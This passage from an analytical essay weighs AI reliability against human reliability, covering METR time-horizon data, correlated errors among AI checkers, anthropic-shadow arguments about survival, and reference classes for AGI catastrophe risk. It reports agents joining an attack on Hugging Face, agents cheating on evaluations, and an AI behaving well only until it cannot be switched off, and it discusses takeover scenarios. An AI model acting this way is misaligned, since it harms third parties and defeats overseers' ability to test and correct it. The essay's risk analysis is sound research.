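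The human measurements are also uncertain. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR's older tasks also include little work that calls for judgement, because a computer had to be able to mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added more open-ended tasks, and that models were weaker on those that needed judgement. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. A model may therefore match a programmer's error rate on tasks that a computer can mark and still make worse decisions about what to program.

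### When errors have a common cause

Even on tasks where GPT-5 succeeded about 50% of the time overall, a second attempt at a task it had failed often had less than an even chance of succeeding. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports a similar finding by Nguyen and Fithian across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

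This matters to anyone who uses one AI system to check another. Suppose that two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If they are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. But if something about the error fools both of them, such as a false statement that appears in all the sources they learned from, the second check adds nothing. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If each checker misses a share q of errors, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then:

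share that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term counts the errors that fool both checkers for the same reason, and the other counts coincidences. With q at 5%, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 2.56% |
| All | 5% |

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and half of those misses have a common cause, the pair misses about ten times as many errors as two independent checkers would. Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. Ten independent checkers would together miss about one error in 10 trillion, but ten that all miss the same 2.5% of errors would still miss at least that many.

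People's errors are not always independent either, as the two reactor operators showed. Doctors who learned from the same textbook can make the same wrong diagnosis. But two doctors differ in training, experience and sleep, whereas two copies of a model are identical until they receive different inputs. So in most cases, copies will probably share more of their errors than people do.

Runs could also fail together because they use the same computers. Zhao compared runs that started at about the same time with runs from different occasions and found no clear sign of this, though the test would often have missed a moderate effect. The shared failures in METR's data more likely come from the tasks.

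Common causes also affect how many patients are harmed on the worst day. Suppose 1,000 doctors and 1,000 copies of a model each handle one case a day, with an error rate of 1%. If the doctors' errors are independent, about 10 patients a day are affected, and more than 25 are affected on fewer than one day in 50,000. Now suppose the copies all make their errors on the same days, perhaps because every case on those days involves the same unfamiliar drug. The average is still 10 errors a day, but there are none on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other day.

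If each error only leads to an extra appointment, errors spread over a year do about as much harm as the same number happening together. The two patterns differ when harm grows faster than the number of errors. A city's hospitals can treat 10 extra emergencies a day but would be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once. Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the difference matters because a popular model may advise millions of people, while one doctor can see only so many patients a day.

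Copies can also act together by communicating. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to a METR report published that August. An error rate for each agent on its own does not indicate how likely such coordination is.

### What copies make easier

The similarity between copies also makes testing easier. A tester can give a model the same input as often as they like, and it won't remember earlier attempts if each run starts afresh. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. A surgeon might not do that many operations in her career, but a company can run a short task 30,000 times in an afternoon.

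Long tasks take more effort to test. METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 runs altogether. In theory this takes about a day, but restarts and human review, including checks for agents that cheated, typically stretch it to at least one to two weeks. The bigger problem is choosing what to test. Thirty thousand runs of one task give a very good estimate for that task, but if the model always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, they are almost no help in predicting how it will do on the next one. The inputs have to vary as much as those the model will meet in use, and nobody can be sure of having thought of every kind.

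A developer who finds a fault in a model can correct it in every copy at once. When a hospital finds that one of its doctors misreads a certain kind of scan, it can retrain her, but doctors elsewhere may go on making the same mistake for years. A fault may also be easier to notice in a model, because 1,000 identical errors on one day stand out more than 10 unrelated ones. Over time, this could make a model safer than a group of people who started with the same error rate.

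A bad update also reaches every copy. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the models that became worse at discrimination on GAIA were new releases, so an upgrade can make it harder to tell which answers are wrong even as it reduces their number. Developers therefore have to retest after each change. Repair also comes after the fault has done some damage. That is acceptable for misread scans, but repair is no use if the first failure is a catastrophe.

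### Pairing a person with an AI system

Another reply is that an AI system does not have to be safe on its own. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because someone reviews its work, but unacceptable without supervision. Radpour (2026) goes further in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, arguing that testing an AI system alone is the wrong way to judge its safety when it will work alongside a person.

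Radpour responds to a benchmark of laboratory safety whose developers concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratories, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. He replies that people also miss hazards, particularly when tired or distracted, and that a model does not get tired. In his main example, the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%. Together they miss 20% × 30% = 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who spots only half the hazards, the AI would reduce the share missed from 50% to 15%.

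These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Radpour gives reasons to expect the errors to differ but doesn't measure how much they do. If half of the researcher's misses have a cause that also makes the AI miss, the pair misses 10% for that reason and another 10% × 20% = 2% by coincidence. The total is 12%, which is twice the figure in his table but still well below the researcher's own 20%.

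The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every warning. If they ignore half of the AI's correct warnings, the pair misses 13%. This could easily happen if the system gives many false alarms, which Radpour treats as a minor drawback.

The argument still holds if the researcher relaxes because the AI is there, as long as their errors remain independent. The researcher could then miss up to two in three hazards before the pair did worse than the researcher used to do alone. The argument fails if the researcher checks only what the AI flags, because the pair then misses at least the 30% of hazards that the AI misses, which is worse than having no AI. Radpour calls errors that become correlated in this way the most dangerous case, but his table leaves this case out.

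He also cites medical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is good evidence that pairs can do better than people alone, but it doesn't show that the doctors' errors and the AI's were independent. The same result could come from a weak AI system with quite different errors or from a strong one that shared many of the doctors' errors. To tell these apart, researchers would have to count how many of the cases that doctors missed without help were also missed by the AI. Radpour recommends that benchmarks measure this overlap, along with how often people follow the AI's advice.

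## What humanity's survival shows about human reliability

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that humanity as a whole is reliable because we live at its mercy and are surviving. The author does not know why this is so, and adds that "if I were a dumb alien, I should not conjure a human into existence".

If humanity were likely to destroy itself in any given year, it would probably have done so by now. It hasn't, so it is probably fairly reliable at avoiding self-destruction in a given year. This reasoning is sound within limits, and its strength depends on how many years there have been in which humanity could have destroyed itself.

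A critic can accept all of that and still object that this is the wrong kind of reliability. Humanity is more than eight billion people who need, watch and restrain one another. Worries about AI are usually about an agent that nobody could restrain, and a record of people under restraint may not show how even a person would behave without it. The alien also knows only that humans have not wiped out humans, and has no idea how they would treat aliens.

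### Eighty-one years of exposure

Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, but for nearly all of that time no group could plausibly have killed everyone. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans, across the wide range of environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Weapons as powerful as nuclear bombs, and the tools to coordinate their use on a large scale, date only from the last century. Only the years since people gained such weapons are evidence of how reliably they avoid destroying themselves, and that period is 81 years if it begins with the first atomic bombs in 1945.

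If the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is *r* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving 81 years is (1 − r)^81:

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Survival is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but much weaker evidence for a risk of 0.1% over one of 1%. The probability of survival is 0.92 if the yearly risk is 0.1% and 0.44 if it is 1%, so the *likelihood ratio*, the first probability divided by the second, is about 2. Someone who thought the two risks equally likely before considering this evidence should give the lower one a probability of about 68%.

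By the same reasoning as for Waymo's death rate, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is about 3.6%. At that rate, humanity would have a 97.5% chance of destroying itself within the next century. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk that is very low or as high as this.

A single best estimate requires an assumption about how likely the various risks seemed beforehand. Laplace's *rule of succession* starts by treating every yearly risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After *s* failures in *n* years, it puts the probability of a failure in the next year at:

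(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no failures in 81 years, this gives 1/83, or 1.2%. Another standard starting point, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, puts more weight on very low and very high risks and gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%. The chance of a catastrophe over the next hundred years would be 55% under the first assumption and 33% under the second.

Neither starting point suits extinction well, since both imply a 50% risk for the first year. Someone who began with a Beta(1, 999) distribution, which implies a 0.1% risk in the first year, would now estimate about 0.09%. So the estimate depends more on what people assumed beforehand than on the 81 years. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that the probability is far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Similarly, knowledge of how governments control their weapons is better evidence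 about the risk than a count of years.

The starting date of 1945 is also generous. The United States had only a handful of atomic bombs that year, far too few to kill everyone. If the exposure began in 1960, the upper bound would rise to 4.4%. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and if so, humanity may have had hardly any exposure to self-inflicted extinction so far. The risk has surely varied too, and was probably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in the mid-1990s. The calculation therefore limits only the average risk over the period, which is a poor guide to the risk in a year when somebody invents a new weapon.

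The longer record is useful for natural risks, which people did face throughout those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so they think the true rate is almost certainly lower, and likely below 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has survived for about 2 million years, which suggests an even lower rate, below 1 in 870,000.

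The upper bound from 81 years is about 500 times as high as 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out risks that our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare, and say they can offer no similar guarantee for those risks. Their result shows that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes rarely wipe out a species like ours. It provides no evidence about how safely people handle weapons that could cause our extinction.

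### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

A more basic objection to the inference is that nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out. Anyone who checks will therefore find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. Philosophers call this kind of bias an *observation selection effect*.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people underestimate the risk of very destructive events because they can only look back on a history that humanity survived. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 2,000 planets in this situation, the volcano would erupt on 1,000, and people would survive on 100 of those. People would also be alive on the 1,000 planets where it didn't erupt. So 1,100 planets would have someone left to study the rocks,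 and 100 of them would have had an eruption. Survivors would therefore put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11, when it was really 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high.

The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They focus mainly on natural disasters, but if their argument works, it should apply to deliberate ones too.

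Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that people who estimate a risk from the historical record should not correct for this gap. The 2,000 planets show what survivors will tend to see if the chance of an eruption is 50%. Real survivors don't know the chance and have to work it out from all their evidence, including the fact that people are still alive.

The disagreement is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. On a dangerous planet, the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and on a calm one it is 1 in 11. An eruption kills everyone 90% of the time on both. A survivor who wants to know which planet this is can reason in two steps:

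1. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% on the dangerous planet and 39% on the calm one. Being alive therefore favours the calm planet by about 281 to 1.
2. Among the survivors of 11 periods, 39% on dangerous planets and 10% on calm ones would find exactly one eruption in the record. The eruption therefore favours the dangerous planet by about 3.9 to 1.

The combined evidence favours the calm planet by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio if eruptions were harmless and people could simply count them. According to Thomas, those who worry about the anthropic shadow focus too much on the second step and neglect the first. The two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of the true one if the record is long enough.

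In the case of the volcano, the fact that people are still alive after many generations is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, even though survivors could never have found a fatal eruption in their past. Thomas also explains why people are tempted to deny this. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish, they learn nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. Survivors seem to be in the same position. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are evidence that there are no small fish. What the net reveals about the pond matters more than whether the catch could have been different, and the same is true of what people's survival reveals about the volcano.

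Thomas then imagines a Martian called Jill, who has studied the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, which an Earthling called Jack could not have done. But Jack and Jill know the same facts about both planets. The only relevant difference is that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill", and Thomas sees no reason why this should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

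This part of the argument is more controversial, as Thomas expects. One could instead ask what people should believe before they know who they are, or even which planet they live on. Learning which person one is can then favour worlds with fewer people, which matters here because an eruption affects how many people there will be. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange exercise. This seems sensible, since otherwise people would need a theory of their own existence before they could estimate the bias of a coin whose flips affected the size of the population.

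Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the selection effect could distort their bounds. If early humans needed some lucky development, such as language, before anyone could study the past, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, even if that development would typically take billions of years. With a high extinction rate, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so very quickly and would find only a short history behind them, whereas humans have found a long one. The bias becomes severe only if science requires a long period of almost fixed length, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks that even in that case no correction is necessary, because surviving the long period is evidence of a low extinction rate.

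The same dispute affects arguments about the safety of particle colliders. The physicists Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that colliders could not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and the Moon with more energy for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. If Thomas is right, those 4.5 billion years are good evidence that colliders are safe.

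The 81 years since 1945 are then evidence too, but they are a very short record. Surviving them is about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, and that likelihood ratio needs no correction for the selection effect.

### What near misses add

Survivors can't observe a catastrophe that kills everyone, but they can count the occasions when one might have happened. In Thomas's model, these occasions are the volcano's non-fatal eruptions. If the volcano has erupted in 4% of generations, people should conclude that the chance of an eruption is about 4% per generation. They can then multiply this by the chance that an eruption is fatal to get the risk of extinction. A non-fatal eruption is a *near miss*, and a record that includes near misses is more informative than a record of survival alone.

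Nuclear weapons have produced several near misses. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data for a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellite and radar data, which showed no missiles, and stood down within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently caused the alarm.

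Two such alarms in 81 years is a rate of 2.5% a year. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear war, these alarms alone imply an average risk of 0.025% a year. If the chance was 1 in 10, the risk was 0.25%, and if it was 1 in 2, the risk was 1.2%. These are risks of nuclear war, so the risk of extinction would be lower. The rate of 2.5% is a minimum, because there were other alarms and governments may have kept some secret.

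We can infer little about how dangerous the two alarms were from the fact that both ended harmlessly. If each had a 1 in 2 chance of leading to war, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance of both ending harmlessly. The details are more useful because they show which safeguards were left. In 1979 the officers had independent sensors to check. In 1983 the ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles, so a good deal depended on Petrov's judgement. Even if he had reported a real attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him and decide to retaliate. Disagreement about how close the world came to war in 1983 is mostly about what those superiors would have done.

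The two cases are fairly good evidence for human reliability in that, in both, people recognised the equipment's false alarm, much as nurses and pilots catch errors before they do harm. But people also built the warning systems, loaded the exercise data and kept thousands of warheads ready to launch at short notice. How reliable humans look therefore depends on whether one judges Petrov or the arrangement that left the decision to him.

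### Lists of failed warnings

People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes point instead to humanity's survival of past technologies. In a public debate on AI risk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories and that people once feared train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He also mentioned a website that collects old newspaper stories with absurd predictions about new inventions. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating those of AI.

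A list like this suffers from *survivorship bias*, the mistake of treating the cases that passed some test as typical of all cases. Thomas gives the example of a man who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He finds ten centenarians who follow it and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he chose only people who had reached 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for it.

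The writer of a list of failed warnings likewise goes looking for failures. A list of 150 failed warnings about new technologies would look just as impressive whether people had given 200 warnings or 10,000, although the failure rate would be 75% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Warnings about passenger airships and certain pesticides were correct, so they don't appear on the list. To estimate fairly how often warnings are right, someone would need to take all the serious warnings from some period and count how many came true. Even that would understate how often warnings are justified, because people sometimes listen to a warning and prevent the harm.

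If a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. And if 20 people predicted that the world would end before 2000, they were all wrong because it didn't. Their failures add nothing to the evidence from survival, except perhaps about the judgement of people who make such predictions.

### Other explanations of survival

*AI demands unprecedented reliability* leaves open why humans have been safe to live with. Good intentions are one possible explanation, but there are several others, most of which would give no reason to expect safety from an AI system more powerful than any human.

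The simplest explanation for humanity's survival is that no individual has had enough power to end it. A president who ordered a nuclear attack would still need officers to pass on the order and crews to launch the missiles, and even a willing crew could not kill everyone. This may change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the researcher Tom Davidson discussed how AI could allow tiny groups to seize power. A group that can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems needs to persuade fewer people to take part.

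People also depend on one another. A ruler needs farmers, engineers, soldiers and taxpayers, so even an unkind ruler has a reason not to kill them. David Duvenaud, another AI researcher, said in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that this could change too. Once AI can do everything people do, and more cheaply, he said, citizens become a liability to the state rather than an asset. They could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, but governments that restricted their liberties might then have an advantage over those that did not.

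Rivals also check one another. Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American leaders have had to consider whether a nuclear attack would bring one in return. The prospect of retaliation deters anyone who would suffer from it. But rivalry also creates danger, since the false alarms from Petrov's satellites and the American warning computers would have mattered little without a rival who might attack.

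Luck may account for the rest. At a yearly risk of 1%, humanity would have a 44% chance of getting through 81 years, so it could have faced a serious risk and survived without unusually good luck.

These explanations are compatible with one another and with good intentions. But the more our survival depended on outside limits, the less it shows about what people are like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the limits of the past 81 years, a kind humanity would have had a 95% chance of surviving and a ruthless one an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. Survival would be strong evidence of kindness only if a ruthless humanity would probably have destroyed itself, but even people with no concern for anyone else would usually prefer not to die in a nuclear war.

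### What people might do without the limits

Research on AI gives a reason to distrust people in unfamiliar positions. A machine-learning system can perform well on inputs like those it trained on and fail badly on different ones, a problem researchers call *distributional shift*. It can also fail on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to fool it. Human values may have similar weaknesses. People learned their moral instincts from a narrow range of situations, and those instincts may give almost random answers outside it. Some researchers call these weaknesses *human safety problems*.

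Suppose a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it help to save it first if nobody will ever restart it? What if other computers are running identical copies? Most people have no instincts worth trusting about this. Refusing to switch anything off isn't a safe choice either, because the game may be using resources that would do more good elsewhere.

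Even an AI system that sincerely tried to help could put people into many such situations. It might give them power faster than they could develop morally. It might produce entertainment far more addictive than today's social media, or moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. People could also use AI to change someone's values on purpose. These attackers would probably have an advantage over defenders, because an attacker can easily test whether the victim has accepted the new values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all contact with outsiders would stop the manipulation, but also stop the victim from learning from them.

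One reply is that people can reason explicitly about new situations, and that this has already worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved. People can also check their reasoning against their instincts. If a theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the feeling that this is wrong may stop someone from acting on it. Reasoning and instinct are both valuable checks, but they can fail together, because people often reason their way to whatever they already want. Nazism and cults show that people can exploit this in others without AI.

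The disagreement is partly about how wide a range of situations people handle sensibly. They may behave badly only in rare and peculiar cases, or they may behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it. Ordinary experience isn't enough to tell which view is right, because nearly all of it comes from situations that people handle sensibly.

Absolute power would be a long way outside the conditions under which humanity has survived. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI system that does so itself. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, but presents the comparison as a rough research note.

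Davidson's argument rests partly on how humans and AI systems come to have their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. But Davidson acknowledges that newer systems may spend much more of their training on completing tasks, which rewards productivity rather than kindness. He wrote this in January 2025, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit that worry better than his description of AI systems as humble and cooperative.

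More importantly, average people are the wrong reference class, because the person in question has decided to take over the world. Davidson expects such people to score unusually high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. To use invented numbers again, if 2% of people are cruel and they are 20 times as likely as others to seize power, then 29% of those who seize it will be cruel. So even if 98% of people are decent, humanity could still have a serious chance of getting a cruel ruler.

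The same selection effect applies to AI. If an AI system takes over, its developers have evidently failed to make it safe, and they have probably had less success giving it good values too. Davidson thinks they may have failed only at making it accept human control, and that its other values could still be fairly good. He also expects a human ruler to be more capable of revenge and sadism than an AI, although someone with complete power and unlimited wealth would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone.

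In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter objected that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, while an AI that had escaped its developers' intentions could have almost any goal. Another answered that nobody has good evidence for this, because no human has ever had that much power. Past conquerors had practical reasons to get on with at least some people. Hitler protected his inner circle while he pursued genocide, but he needed their help. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred, he might have killed almost everyone.

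The first commenter replied that, apart from their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people. Whether they want to be loved or feared, they need other people around. This is a good reason to expect a human ruler to keep some people alive, but not to expect those people to live well. The second commenter thought a ruler might come to prefer the company of AIs, which could be funnier and friendlier than any human. History can't settle this, but the first commenter was surely right that oppression differs from extinction, because a population that survives under a tyrant may one day be free.

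These doubts also affect plans to make AI safe by giving it human preferences. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral track record suggests such plans could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

### Other species, and the evidence of restraint

Even a perfect record of humans living safely with one another would not have reassured the alien. People have had power over other species for a long time, and about 543 species of vertebrates have disappeared since 1900, according to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. How well members of a group treat each other is weak evidence of how they treat outsiders. For the same reason, AI systems that cooperated perfectly with one another could still be dangerous to people.

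An unfamiliar mind can still be reliable. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that image-recognition models seem to classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways, yet can be reliable enough for practical use. AI systems with strange motives might also be reliable enough to use. But according to the paper, once such systems are smarter than people, it is extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down opportunities to gain power over humans.

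The best defence of the survival argument relies more on how people use the smaller powers they have than on humanity's continued existence. A cook could poison a restaurant full of customers, and a driver could steer into a crowd. People have such opportunities billions of times a day and almost never take them. Fear of punishment explains some of this restraint, but probably not all, since many people would have a fair chance of getting away with such acts.

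Experiments try to separate the two motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer an even split, although this varies between cultures. A selfish player might do the same to avoid a rejection. When the second player has no veto, people tend to give less, but many still give something, so the threat of rejection explains only part of the generosity.

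Governments have also shown restraint when the limits on them were weak. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them against the Soviet Union. Later, the United States lost the war in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent had any. Leaders had selfish reasons for restraint in all these cases, such as the small size of the early arsenal and the likely reaction of other countries. Still, a leader who cared only about winning would probably have come closer to using nuclear weapons.

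This is evidence that most people are reluctant to commit mass murder, and it is stronger than the evidence from the 81 years alone because it covers far more opportunities. It is less helpful for predicting what someone would do with absolute power, because people who seek such power are not typical, and those who want it most have good reason to behave well until they get it. An AI system that wanted power would have the same reason to behave well while people could still switch it off.

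## Which past cases bear on an AI catastrophe

No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so there is no failure rate to measure. A probability based on history has to come from other events, such as the spread of humans across the world or the invention of nuclear weapons. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of such figures in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He wanted a *prior* for the chance that superhuman AGI wipes out humanity within fifty years, meaning a starting estimate that people could adjust using arguments about AI itself.

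His averages for the different reference classes vary by a factor of more than 1,000:

| Reference class | Average estimate of extinction within 50 years | What it has in common with AI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | A more capable newcomer takes resources that others need | People design AI systems, but mammoths did not design people |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | A new technology could plausibly cause a disaster | Earlier inventions had no goals |
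| Product defects | 2.29% | Companies try to make a product safe and sometimes fail | Most defects harm few people, and the maker can recall the product |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | It is the same kind of technology | No system so far could have killed everyone |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | The threat would have to kill people everywhere | An asteroid does not look for survivors |

### Where the numbers come from

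The species estimate starts with the megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. About half of these species died out shortly after humans arrived. If superhuman AGI would be to people what people were to those animals, the risk is 50%. But humans are one of the eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no other that has driven species to extinction, so he divides by eight, which gives about 6%. Dividing instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. He also considers mammals that people introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and each new plant-eater had no effect.

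He then has to decide how quickly an AI would act. Humans wiped out hardly anything in their first fifty years, so an AI working at the same pace would pose almost no risk in that time. If speed depends on computation, an AI could get through the equivalent of human history within fifty years. Depending on these choices, the megafauna example alone can give estimates of 50%, 6%, 0.1% or nearly zero, so the reference-class problem recurs within a single class.

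The most suggestive evidence in this class is that the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived abruptly, lost 62% to 80% of their megafauna, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with a sudden jump in AI capability, but the parallel is rough because scientists still disagree about how much of the loss changes in climate caused.

For inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story that ended in something like extinction. None of them caused it. He used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) starting point, as in the estimate from humanity's survival since 1945. With *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is:

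0.5 / (n + 1)

His 5% estimate counts nine broad categories of invention, and his 0.6% estimate counts about 81 separate inventions. Both use the same historical record, so the eightfold difference comes from whether related inventions count once or several times. He thinks the class gives something like an upper bound, because the formula starts from a 50% risk. The record itself rules out little. Even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all.

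For AI systems to date, Freitas-Groff fitted several probability distributions to the deaths recorded in a database of AI incidents, to estimate the probability of an incident that kills 8 billion people. The normal distribution gave zero. The Pareto distribution, which allows for rare but enormous events, gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. The database had at most a few dozen deadly incidents, and none of the distributions passed a test of fit. His 0.07% estimate for this class is therefore an average of many zeros and a few extrapolations far beyond the data, and he calls the class uninformative about extinction.

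The incident data show that a risk that is tiny for each AI developer can be large for the industry. About 0.03% of the AI companies founded since 1982 had reported a "critical" incident, which means one that killed many people, seriously disrupted a country or nearly did either. If each company independently had that same risk, the chance of at least one critical incident among them would be 99%. However, developers' failures are unlikely to be independent.

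The last class contains asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons, nuclear war and similar threats. Human extinction has never happened, so these numbers come from assumptions about how often such events occur and how many people they would kill. The 0.005% also accounts for the chance that the event never happens. Someone who wants to know the risk once superhuman AGI exists would do better to use the risk per event, such as per biological attack, which Freitas-Groff puts at 0.12% on average, more than 20 times the 0.005% figure.

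He expects even this to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very difficult and an AI might do it on purpose. However, scientists have good evidence that a large asteroid could cause a mass extinction, while the case that AI could do so rests mainly on argument.

Freitas-Groff also includes governments and companies, since they can do things that no individual can. He measures the share of resources they control, and does not use them to estimate extinction because organisations usually absorb people rather than kill them. Government spending, for example, is about 44% of the American economy, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. This class shows how a more capable entity can accumulate power without violence. But organisations are made of people, who can resign or refuse an order, and who often hand over resources willingly.

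Across the reference classes that measure control, he estimates that superhuman AGI would take over between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He was surprised that these figures were so much higher than those for extinction. Some of the gap arises because he counts the share of work that machines could automate as a measure of control, even though a company that automates its payroll still controls its money.

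### How the weights decide the answer

Suppose someone uses only the first and last classes in the table. With equal weight on each, the risk of extinction is:

0.5 × 6.69% + 0.5 × 0.005% = about 3.3%

With 5% of the weight on the species class and 95% on known threats, the combined estimate is about 0.34%. Nearly all of that still comes from the species class, so the estimate is roughly 6.69% multiplied by that class's weight, which no historical frequency determines.

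The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. The calculation above uses the arithmetic mean, which makes sense if the weights are probabilities, with a 5% chance that the arrival of AI resembles the arrival of humans and a 95% chance that it resembles an asteroid. Freitas-Groff also reports geometric means, which give more influence to very low estimates. With equal weights, the geometric mean for the same two classes is about 0.2%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 3.3%.

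He gives the species class the most weight, followed by known extinction threats. His estimate of the risk of extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets all the classes. He calls the study a rough, non-academic exercise, admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with his models, and asks readers not to treat the result as the final word.

The study gives the species average as 6.69% in the summary but 8.24% later. For AI systems to date, the geometric mean is higher than the stated maximum, which is impossible. That maximum is the same as the ten-year one, so it probably wasn't updated. These slips make little difference because the range is so wide.

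Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is large enough to take seriously, but that most reference classes do not support a risk above 50%. The first conclusion depends on accepting the species or the inventions as relevant. Someone who rejects both, and product defects as well, is left with estimates of 0.07% and 0.005%. The study can't show that this person is wrong, but it does show which comparisons they have to reject, and they should be able to give reasons for rejecting them.

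### Humans as the reference class

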